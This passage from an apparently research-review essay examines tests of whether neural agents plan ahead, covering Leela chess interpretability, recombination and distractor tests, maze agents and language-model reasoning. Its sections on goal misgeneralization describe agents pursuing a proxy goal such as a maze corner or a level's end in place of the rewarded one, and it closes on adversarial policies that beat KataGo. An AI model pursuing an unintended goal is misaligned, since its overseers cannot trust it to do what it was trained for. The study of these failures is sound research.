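Jenner replied that the compositions were probably too hard. Leela may often have chosen the right first move because it looked natural, without finding the reason it worked. If so, the weak network should also give many of these moves a fair probability, and Leela should often go wrong later in the line. Jenner agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength but thought "ruling out" went too far. Filtering the compositions with the weak network would have addressed the problem,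 but p.b. worried that critics would object to puzzles chosen because networks fail them.

The disagreement comes partly from treating look-ahead and search as the same thing. The post tests for deliberate calculation through possible outcomes, whereas Jenner and colleagues claimed that Leela follows one line in some positions. The post's results are reasonable evidence against a general search that reliably finds mates at these depths, but much weaker evidence against look-ahead over three or five moves in selected puzzles. On those puzzles, Jenner and colleagues found that patching the third move's square also lowered Leela's estimated chance of winning, so the value output depends on the future move there.

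The low average confidence doesn't rule out occasional look-ahead either. If Leela found the mate in one of every seven solved puzzles and was then certain of winning, but estimated its chances at 30% in the others, the average would be 40%. But p.b. also compared the full distributions for solved and unsolved puzzles and found no big difference, so a large group of confidently solved mates is unlikely.

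The rise in success with length is weaker evidence, because the test doesn't separate length from difficulty. The post suggests that short compositions have more surprising first moves, since the composer has fewer moves to fit something artistic into. Leela could therefore do worse on short mates even if looking further ahead were harder for it.

Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend when they tested the newer network on ordinary Lichess puzzles. Accuracy fell from 99.6% for a mate in one to 97.0%, 89.0%, 77.6% and 70.7% for mates in two, three, four and five. The decline could reflect a depth limit, but it could also come from ordinary errors accumulating over more moves, if a puzzle counts as solved only when every move is right. Suppose that after a correct first move, each puzzle is as hard as an average puzzle one move shorter. Dividing each score by the one before it then gives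 first-move accuracies of 97%, 92%, 87% and 91% for mates in two to five. On these assumptions, finding the first move of a mate in five is no harder than finding that of a mate in four.

A better test would compare short and long puzzles whose correct first moves are assigned the same probability by the weak network. It would also vary the number of plausible replies independently of length, since extra replies should hinder a search that examines them one at a time more than they hinder look-ahead along a single line. Length may overstate the depth of search a puzzle requires, because a solution can continue long after the advantage is obvious. Experimenters could instead measure how far ahead a standard engine has to search before it settles on the right first move.

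### Solutions that the last layers discard

All these tests assume that if the network finds the solution, it will play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions in which the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied apparently finds the solution but plays another move. They read a move from each layer by skipping the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the output stage. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the last three layers raised the rating from 1117 to 2268, so late layers usually improve play. However, in some puzzles a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output chose another.

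The researchers collected 8,648 such positions, using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty. They also required the full network to find the rest of the winning line given the first move. The line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two. It involves a sacrifice in 87.3%. In 68.3%, the network favored a quiet move, which neither captures anything nor gives check.

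With 15 layers to read from, some layers will give the right move by chance. To test whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three analyses on the overridden positions. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Cutting the connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of cases, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the last part of the final layer removed it. These averages show that look-ahead was generally working in positions where the network failed, though they don't prove that it produced the answer in every one of the 8,648 positions.

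The cause seems to be a preference for safe play. Sandmann and colleagues measured each layer's preferences with formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which score factors such as king safety and threats. Earlier layers favored attacking moves, and later ones increasingly favored protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They then edited the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. After this edit, the network solved 71.7% of the overridden puzzles.

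This recovery rate overstates how directly the edit uncovers hidden solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit raised success from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. It recovered 62.4% of the overridden puzzles, but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may therefore come from a general push toward forcing moves, which are often the solution to puzzles. But edits in random directions helped much less, which supports the idea that safe play is a cause of the overrides.

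When the researchers ran the tree search used in training on the overridden puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network would therefore have learned to play that move, not reject it, if these positions had come up in training. A preference for safety probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The complete engine still finds the solution with enough search, but a network playing alone cannot correct the mistake this way. *Beyond Search-Imitation* conjectures that further training on game results would restore the right move.

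Failing a depth test therefore does not show that look-ahead is absent. In many of the positions where Leela misses a mate in two, it still represents the third move and uses it. Judging by the numbers for the general puzzle set, a middle layer had found the solution in about 450 of some 1,140 failures, or two in five. Some of those were probably lucky hits, but the share is too large for a failure to be strong evidence against look-ahead.

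The newer network can fail even at a depth of one. In a position from Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Removing a white pawn that plays no part in the mate raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defense.

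Small changes that leave the solution intact can reveal an ability that is not apparent in the original position. Another check is to play the missed move for the network and read its value output. In 97% of the overridden puzzles, Leela rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after its own move. Playing the move for the network provides one step of look-ahead, so this check can show that the network recognizes a good position, but not that it looked ahead to that position when choosing its move.

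## Familiar parts in new combinations

Experimenters can keep every part of a problem familiar and change only how the parts fit together. An agent that evaluates the consequences of its actions should cope when familiar subgoals appear in a new arrangement, while an agent that has stored an action for each whole situation should fail because the new arrangement matches nothing it has stored.

An agent that has learned each subgoal as a separate skill and chains the skills together is harder to rule out. It picks a subgoal within reach, completes it, and moves on to whatever remains. This works whenever the subgoals don't interfere with one another, so the agent passes many recombination tests without predicting anything.

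### Two keys and two doors

Suppose an agent on a grid has to open a red door and a blue door, and each key lies next to its door. The agent trains on one color at a time and sees both together only in the test. There, the red key is two steps to the agent's left, and the blue key is five steps to its right, in a side room.

In one test level the agent can take the keys in any order. Going left first takes 2 + 7 = 9 steps, and going right first takes 5 + 7 = 12. A chaining agent that always heads for the nearest key takes 9 steps, and so does an agent that compares both orders.

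In the trap level, picking up the red key permanently closes a gate across the only entrance to the blue key's room. The chaining agent takes the red key after two steps and can't finish. An agent that looks ahead should go right first and finish in 12 steps. The test is fair only if the agent knows what the gate does, so the red training levels should also contain the gate, but there it should close off an empty room.

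The control level has the same gate and looks just as new, but the blue room has a second entrance equally close, so the gate makes no difference. If an agent fails here as well, the unfamiliar appearance is probably the cause. The control also reveals an agent that follows one extra rule, to fetch any key behind a gate first, because that agent gets through the trap but wastes three steps in the control.

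| Agent | Any order | Control | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored whole situations | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Chains skills, nearest key first | 9 steps | 9 steps | Gets stuck |
| Chains skills, gated key first | 9 steps | 12 steps | 12 steps |
| Looks ahead | 9 steps | 9 steps | 12 steps |

With two keys, a random order works half the time. If four keys have only one safe order, a random order works 1 time in 24. Even then, passing is evidence that the agent looks ahead, but not that it searches, because it could pass without comparing the orders.

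### Locked boxes and vanishing zones

In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues built an early test called Box-World, a game set in a small room of locked boxes. The boxes contain keys to other boxes, and one contains the goal, a gem. Each key works only once, so opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable. Solving some test levels required a pairing of key and lock that had appeared only on wrong paths in training. An agent whose network relates every object to every other solved 97% of these levels, and one without that mechanism solved 13%. The first agent also solved more than 88% of levels that required opening six to ten boxes in a row, after training on levels that required at most four.

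In one version of Box-World, the agent can always open whichever lock matches its key, so a reactive rule is enough. In the harder version, a key fits several locks, and only one of them leads to the gem. An agent might still solve this version without comparing branches, by tracing the solution back from the gem, as networks did in the star graphs. Longer wrong paths shouldn't make tracing back harder, yet the agents needed more rounds of relating objects when wrong paths were three boxes long instead of one. This hints that the agents did some checking of the wrong paths, although longer paths also put more objects in the room.

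Chaining alone can work well on unfamiliar tasks. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a chaining agent. They trained it on single subgoals, such as reaching a blue zone while avoiding green ones, then gave it unfamiliar tasks made of several subgoals. Its average success rate was between 95% and 99% in four groups of tasks. DeepLTL, an earlier system that takes in the whole sequence of upcoming subgoals, averaged between 76% and 91%. Considering more of the future was a handicap here, and Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's trouble partly to sequences longer than any in its training. They also note that an agent that takes subgoals greedily can miss a solution that exists.

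In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) changed one of these environments so that a greedy choice can make a later subgoal unreachable. A simulated robot moves among colored zones, and the first time it enters a purple zone, every green zone disappears for the rest of the episode. They compared Guo and colleagues' chaining agent with their own system, StructLTL, which takes later subgoals into account.

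| Task | Chaining agent | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks that never require both purple and green | 92–100% | 93–99% |
| Visit purple and green, in either order | 51% | 95% |
| Visit purple or red, then green | 49% | 95% |
| Two longer tasks that require both purple and green | 13%, 25% | 81%, 84% |

This is close to the trap level, and the five tasks in the top row serve as a rough control. The chaining agent's 51% is about what we would expect if it goes to whichever color is more convenient and purple is more convenient half the time.

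StructLTL's success doesn't show that its network looks ahead, however. A hand-written program lists the possible sequences of subgoals, a learned value function scores them, and the robot follows the sequence with the highest score. This search over sequences takes place outside the network. The scores may not come from prediction either. StructLTL trained in this environment on random sequences of up to two subgoals, so it had probably attempted purple followed by green many times and failed whenever it entered purple first. A network could learn a low score for that pair from those failures alone. A stricter test would leave the pair out of training but still let the robot see green zones disappear.

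### Skills that work alone and fail together

An agent can also fail a recombination test because one skill leaves it in a state from which the next skill fails. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) describes robot skills, such as grasping and placing, that worked well from prepared starting positions but stalled when the robot ran them one after another. In a chain, each skill starts from wherever the previous one left the arm, the camera and the object.

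Other failures occur when information has to pass between subgoals. *MobileWeave* (2026) compares three kinds of training for agents that operate phone apps.

| Failed runs, by type of error | Single tasks | Several independent goals | Goals that depend on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a subgoal | 60 | 12 | 13 |
| Finished one subgoal, never reached the next | 126 | 86 | 69 |
| Carried a value over wrongly | 38 | 33 | 20 |

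Training on several goals was enough to make the agents attempt all of them. The agents improved most at passing results between goals when the training goals depended on one another.

Agents can also struggle when familiar steps must be done in a fixed order. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested six models in ALFWorld, a simulated household. One model, Decider v1.2, succeeded in 83% of tasks that involved two objects in no fixed order. Its success rate was 56% when it had to clean an object before putting it away, 19% when it had to heat one first, and 40% when it had to cool one first. The other five models showed the same pattern, and the paper found that they pursued an easier subgoal instead of the one that had to come first. But cleaning, heating and cooling also require extra skills, so order may not explain the whole difference. A better control would be to have the agent heat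 one object and put away a different one, which takes the same skills but can be done in any order.

Two studies of language models suggest how much practice with combinations matters. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) left a third of the skills out of one stage of training. Adding them back one at a time didn't carry over well to longer combinations, but adding back combinations that contained them did. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. A small model learned to produce the pattern A/B + C and then its four-number extensions, even though all of them had been removed from training. These models write out their answers, but the results still suggest a fairer design for the key test. The agent could train on red with green and on green with blue, and meet red with blue only in the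 test. A failure would then be harder to blame on a lack of practice with combinations.

### Joining segments of separate training runs

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, researchers call a related ability "stitching." For example, an agent might have traveled from A to B in some training runs and from B to C in others, but never from A to C. Researchers then test whether it can make the whole trip.

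Many older tests didn't require agents to combine familiar parts in new ways. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) found that most pairs of start and goal in a popular set of maze tests had already occurred together in the training data. On new mazes without this flaw, agents that learn by imitating recorded actions struggled, and ten times as much data barely helped. The paper also includes a task where some recordings show only one key being collected, others show only a second key being collected, and the agent must then collect both. Neither key is sealed off, so chaining the two recorded behaviors would be enough to succeed.

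An agent can stitch without looking ahead. Suppose a goal's value shrinks by 10% for every step of distance, B is five steps from C, and A is five steps from B. On runs from B to C, the agent learns that B is worth 0.9^5, or 0.59, when C is the goal. Temporal-difference learning updates each state's value from the value of the state after it, so on runs from A to B the agent can then learn that A is worth 0.9^10, or 0.35. The agent has joined the two routes during training, so in the test it follows a heuristic and takes the action with the highest learned value.

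*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compared temporal-difference learning with Monte Carlo learning, which uses only the outcomes of complete runs. The agents carried boxes around an open grid. In one task, they trained only on moving boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighboring quarter, then were tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference agent was nearly perfect, while the Monte Carlo agents did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference agent's success rate fell to 0%.

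The agents failed partly because of the states they passed through. An agent should move all the boxes to a neighboring quarter before taking any of them on to the goal. If it carries one box ahead while others are left behind, it creates an arrangement that never appeared in training. So the agent may know every segment of the route and still fail in the states between them.

In another task, one of three boxes started on its target during training and none did in the test. Efficient solutions stay within arrangements the agent already knows. Most agents of both kinds did nearly as well as in training, and larger networks narrowed the remaining gap. Bortkiewicz and colleagues removed Sokoban's walls and let agents lift boxes, so no move was irreversible. This isolates stitching, but also means that neither task can be used to distinguish chaining from looking ahead.

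Transformers trained on written paths through a graph have similar trouble. *ALPINE* (2024) found that they don't learn that one node can reach another when the route combines segments from different training paths. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) improved results on such paths by training networks to predict several upcoming nodes at once. Making the networks more complex helped only marginally, unlike in the box tasks, so larger networks don't always solve the problem.

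### Larger mazes and mazes with loops

Adding a loop to a maze connects familiar corridors in a new way, while enlarging it can just add more of them. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested both changes on networks from earlier studies. The networks take a picture of a maze and return a picture of the shortest route. They had been trained only on 9-by-9 loop-free mazes that always started at a dead end.

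One of them, DT-Net, is a recurrent network that can run for any number of rounds. With 3,000 rounds, it solved every test maze up to 99 by 99, which has 121 times the area of a training maze. Someone who had tested only size might have taken this as strong evidence of search.

When the researchers opened walls at random to create loops in the mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell quickly, and more than 30 rounds of computation didn't help. Its answers were wrong because they contained whole loops instead of a single route. Dead-end filling makes the same mistake. This method closes any cell with only one way out, unless it is the start or the goal, and repeats until no such cells remain. That leaves only the correct route in a maze without loops, but if there are loops, they stay open as well.

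Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. DT-Net gave the same answer as dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, whether or not that answer was correct. Dead-end filling never compares routes. As with the larger Sokoban levels, a local rule applied enough times can account for success at any size.

DT-Net's behavior doesn't perfectly match dead-end filling. When the starting point had more than one way out, its accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72%, though dead-end filling would still have worked. The network seems to have learned something that behaves like the method only under its training conditions.

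The network may also have failed on loops because it learned the wrong goal, as Knutson and colleagues suggest. In the training mazes, the shortest route was always the same set of cells as whatever remained after filling the dead ends, so training did not favor either goal over the other.

The researchers then trained new networks on mazes with a few loops, made by opening each wall with a probability of 1%. This raised overall accuracy dramatically, especially for DT-Net. But the new networks did worse on larger mazes, and the ability to solve those had looked the most like an algorithm. The researchers also couldn't match the new networks' behavior to any known method.

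### A chess network on boards it had never seen

Recombination tests in chess can separate knowing the rules from choosing good moves, because a program can check both. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 528 million positions from online games. Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, had labeled each position with the best move. The transformer picks its move in a single forward pass, and nothing forces that move to be legal.

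Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted to another piece. These boards had more pieces of some type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops of one side on squares of the same color. The researchers then tested the network on boards like these and on others further from its training, including positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The most extreme boards held two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights.

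| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with excluded boards | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

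The network clearly learned how pieces move in general, separately from the boards it was trained on. Even in the crowded positions, nine in ten of its moves were legal. On the puzzles with excluded boards, its only illegal moves were with pieces that had to stay in place to shield the king.

Its choice of moves held up much less evenly. The gap between the two sets of puzzles is only 2.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 puzzles in each set. But each puzzle has one move that stands out, and a heuristic that recognizes a mating pattern around the king may work just as well with an extra queen elsewhere on the board. This result therefore doesn't favor search as an explanation over flexible pattern recognition.

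Chance levels help interpret the other rows. In a shuffled starting position, Mészáros and colleagues count about 12 moves that the network or Stockfish might realistically play. Random choice among them would match Stockfish's first choice 8% of the time and fall in its top ten 83% of the time. The network's 22.7% is well above chance, but its 88.8% is only slightly above. A board with nine knights and three rooks has very roughly 70 legal moves, so random choice would score about 1.4% and 14%. The network's 2.0% and 13.8% are no better than that. With so many pieces against a lone king, several moves may win equally well, so agreement with Stockfish probably understates the quality of play. Still, the scores give no evidence that the network worked out the consequences of its moves.

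Mészáros and colleagues compared the network with engines that search by having it play complete games in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess it came third of six, with a rating 341 points above the weakest engine and 117 below the strongest. In Chess960 it came fifth, 117 points above the weakest and 350 below the strongest. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a version of Stockfish adapted to those rules.

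An engine that searches calculates afresh in each position, so unusual arrangements should weaken its play less than that of a network that relies on familiar ones. The Chess960 result fits this account. So does the network's rating on the site Lichess, which was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Many of its opponents there were people, who also depend on remembered patterns and lose some of that advantage when the pieces start elsewhere. But the ratings come from different pools of players, and the researchers couldn't choose who played. Even a network that searched might have lost ground to Stockfish if its search used value estimates learned from ordinary positions.

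Unlike the trap level, none of these boards isolates an interaction between familiar parts. A chess version could start with a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, that the network plays correctly. The experimenters would add a second black queen, which no training board contained. The added queen is harmless on the control board, but on the trap board it can force checkmate in three moves once the knight leaves its square. Both boards look equally strange and the fork is legal on both, so only an agent that considers the consequences has a reason to play the fork on the control board but not on the trap board.

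## Distractors that look like the goal

A distractor shares surface features with the goal but does not lead to it, like the green frame around a dead end in the earlier maze example. The simplest prediction is that an agent following rules based on those features will head for distractors and an agent that searches will not.

This prediction can fail for both kinds of agent, because a searching agent may be searching for green frames, and a rule-following agent may have learned to avoid green dead ends. The red-seeking lunar lander doesn't search, but a searching lander with the same goal would also steer into the crater. Approaching a distractor is therefore evidence of what an agent pursues, but experimenters need a second measurement to learn how it chooses its route.

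### Crossing the object with the route

Suppose an agent has learned to leave square rooms through exits that always had green frames. Each test room has one object in the wall, four squares east of the agent. It is either an exit with a gray frame or a shallow niche with a green one. In half the rooms, the agent can walk straight to the object in four steps. In the other half, a U-shaped wall around the agent opens only to the west, so the shortest route begins with two steps away from the object and takes 12 steps.

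The table compares four agents. Two search for the shortest route to their target, and two follow the rule of taking any step that reduces their straight-line distance to it.

| Agent | Gray exit, direct | Gray exit, detour | Green niche, direct | Green niche, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, pursues exits | 4 steps | 12 steps | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Rule, pursues exits | 4 steps | Stuck at the wall | Ignores it | Ignores it |
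| Search, pursues green | Ignores it | Ignores it | 4 steps | 12 steps |
| Rule, pursues green | Ignores it | Ignores it | 4 steps | Stuck at the wall |

The simple prediction covers only the direct route to the niche. The two agents that pursue green behave identically on that route but differently on the detour.

An agent with no interest in an object may still bump into it while wandering, so the experimenter also needs rooms with a blank wall in the object's place to measure how often the agent reaches that spot by chance. Rooms with both objects at equal distances would reveal an agent that prefers one but settles for the other.

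A memorized rule can still pass the detour test. An agent that follows the wall whenever something blocks its way will get out of the U without comparing routes. To detect this, the experimenter could lengthen the wall on one side, so that going around takes 12 steps one way and 16 the other, and vary which side is shorter. An agent that searches for the shortest route will take 12 steps every time, while one that always turns the same way will average 14. A rule to go around the side where the wall ends sooner would also pass this test, so the detours need to vary in more than one respect. Failing the test doesn't rule out search either, because the agent's search budget may be too small to find a 12-step route.

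### A maze agent trained to find cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent, a 15-layer network, that sees a picture of a maze and gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner, so the agent could have learned to go to the cheese or to the corner. The mazes have no loops, so when the cheese is elsewhere, the routes to the cheese and to the corner usually split at a junction.

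In 5,239 mazes with such a junction, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. In many of the others, it went toward the corner. A statistical model that used three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the junction, or closer to the junction in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the situation.

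The straight-line distance is the most relevant of the three to the question of search. A search for the shortest route should depend only on the number of steps, because the agent can't walk through walls. But the straight-line distance still helped predict the agent's choice after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent. The effect was small, since dropping this distance from the model lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was also inconsistent. In all 13 networks trained with different cheese areas, more steps to the cheese made the agent less likely to go there, while a longer straight-line distance did so in only nine. Even a consistent effect would be compatible with search, because an agent could choose between the cheese and the corner partly by how near the cheese looks, and then search for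 a route to whichever it chose.

The researchers also looked inside the network and found that about halfway through, 11 of its 128 channels have high values at the location of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. In another intervention, they raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

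This is close to what Flint calls retargetability, but it is only partial. The edits worked less well for places far from the route between the start and the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

These experiments are good evidence that the network represents the location of a goal and uses it to choose moves, but they don't show how the network finds a route there. Dead-end filling, which never compares routes, would also work in these mazes, and changing the target would redirect both dead-end filling and a search. Mazes with two routes of different lengths to the same cheese would be more informative, especially if researchers could find partial routes in the network's activity, as they did in the Sokoban agent.

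The cheese agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which also describes agents trained on CoinRun, a game of running and jumping past enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They counted these runs separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, to distinguish pursuing a different goal from losing skill. But an agent can run right and jump over whatever is in front of it without any search, so we can learn little from this result about how the agent chooses its moves.

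CoinRun also shows why the blank-wall control matters. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's score is therefore little evidence that it pursued the coin. Variety in training can also remove the failure, so that an agent learns to resist a distractor without learning to search. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect it wherever it was.

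### Irrelevant material in problems for language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, though mostly on models that reason in writing before they answer.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves remained optimal, but three quarters of the suboptimal ones went toward the key.

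In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because picking up the key didn't make the route longer, and an agent that had compared the routes could have used the key to break the tie.

Logic problems allow finer control. In the benchmark from *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a distractor is a rule that shares terms with the problem but never changes an answer. For example, if the solution needs the rule that every baker sings, and swimming is irrelevant, a distractor might be that every baker swims. With 20 distractors instead of none, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.65% to 98.78% (from two errors in 576 problems to seven), and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.94% to 76.56%.

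Other recent tests also found large differences between models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept the solution at four steps and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B made no errors with 128, while the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information during a problem, some of it irrelevant. Irrelevant updates made GPT-5.1 wrongly change its answer 0.9% of the time, compared with 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on the easier problems. But relevant updates shifted GPT-5.1's confidence only about 1.3 times as much as irrelevant ones, so a distractor can affect a model without changing its answer.

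Distractors can make searching harder, so a drop in accuracy on problems that contain them isn't evidence against search. A model that starts from "Ann is a baker" and works forward has to consider swimming as well as singing, so each distractor may add a branch. A fair control would add equally long rules about unrelated things, which lengthen the problem without adding branches.

Adding distractors at several depths should help too. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with math word problems in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* On five-step problems, the share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one irrelevant item to 19% with 15. GPT-4.1's share fell from 26% to 2%. The paper reports that distractors do more harm in deeper problems, based on a formula in which errors grow as a power of the number of irrelevant items. For Grok-3-Beta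 on these five-step problems, the exponent is about 0.49, which would nearly quadruple the error rate between one item and 15. The error rate rose only from 57% to 81%, so the formula is poor evidence for the effect of depth. The researchers also added an external search that kept the partial solutions a second model scored as most promising. This improved results on unfamiliar problems by up to 6.29%, so search can help against distractors when the scoring is reliable.

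In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared unrelated text with lookalikes, which they generated from each question and filtered to remove any that helped answer it. The table gives average scores over 11 tests.

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
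| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

Lookalikes lowered average scores the most, but the averages are harmonic means, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply. Gemini's score on one test of finding facts across several documents fell from 84 to 33 with lookalikes. On competition mathematics, it scored 83.2 with lookalikes and 81.3 with random documents. The large losses seem to come mostly from tasks in which the model has to decide which text to trust, and a model could get that wrong no matter how far ahead it searches.

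More reasoning doesn't reliably help models ignore distractors. Lee and colleagues found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as the written reasoning got longer, though harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers. They often treated these objects as evidence. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models coped better than others with irrelevant quantities in math problems but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. Quantities that belonged to a related person or thing caused the most errors.

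Sometimes the whole problem resembles a more familiar one. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version whose conditions are changed so that the contestant should not switch. Several models still recommended switching, apparently because they matched the question to the famous problem and gave its answer without working through the changes.

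### Chess experts and a familiar checkmate

People who can calculate ahead make similar mistakes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position allowed a smothered mate, a pattern every trained player knows, in five moves and a less familiar checkmate in three, counting only the winner's moves. In a second version, a bishop stood on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter solution.

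Every player noticed the smothered mate first, then looked for something shorter. All of the grandmasters found the shorter mate, as did half of the international masters, who rank just below them, but only 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters did. Everyone who missed it found it in the second version, so they knew enough to find it. When the familiar solution was available, the international masters did about as well as players some 600 rating points weaker did when it wasn't.

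These experts saw the second version after the first, so extra time with a similar position might have helped them. A comparison in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later summary by the same researchers, makes this unlikely. Experts who saw only the second version solved it in 37 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for those who had already seen the first. The summary also describes an eye-tracking experiment in which candidate masters said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate.

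A search can choose only among the candidates it generates, and here the familiar solution seems to have kept the better one from becoming a candidate. The chess network Leela, by contrast, sometimes fails later, when its last layers discard a winning move that a middle layer favored. The experts' evaluation of moves still worked, since *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) found that every expert avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. A searching system may therefore have more trouble rejecting a distractor that works but isn't the best option than one that fails outright. Tests that use only useless distractors would miss this weakness.

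### Programs that search and still go wrong

*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) tested agents that search by design, planning with a learned model of their surroundings. Their success rate fell substantially when the researchers added moving objects that looked like the target. Training with the extra objects present didn't reliably fix this. The models had trouble identifying which object's movements mattered for the task, so the agents planned using bad predictions.

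The most thoroughly studied case is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The table shows how often that opponent won when KataGo searched more or fewer positions per move.

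| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The opponent is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. In Go, a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program, even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

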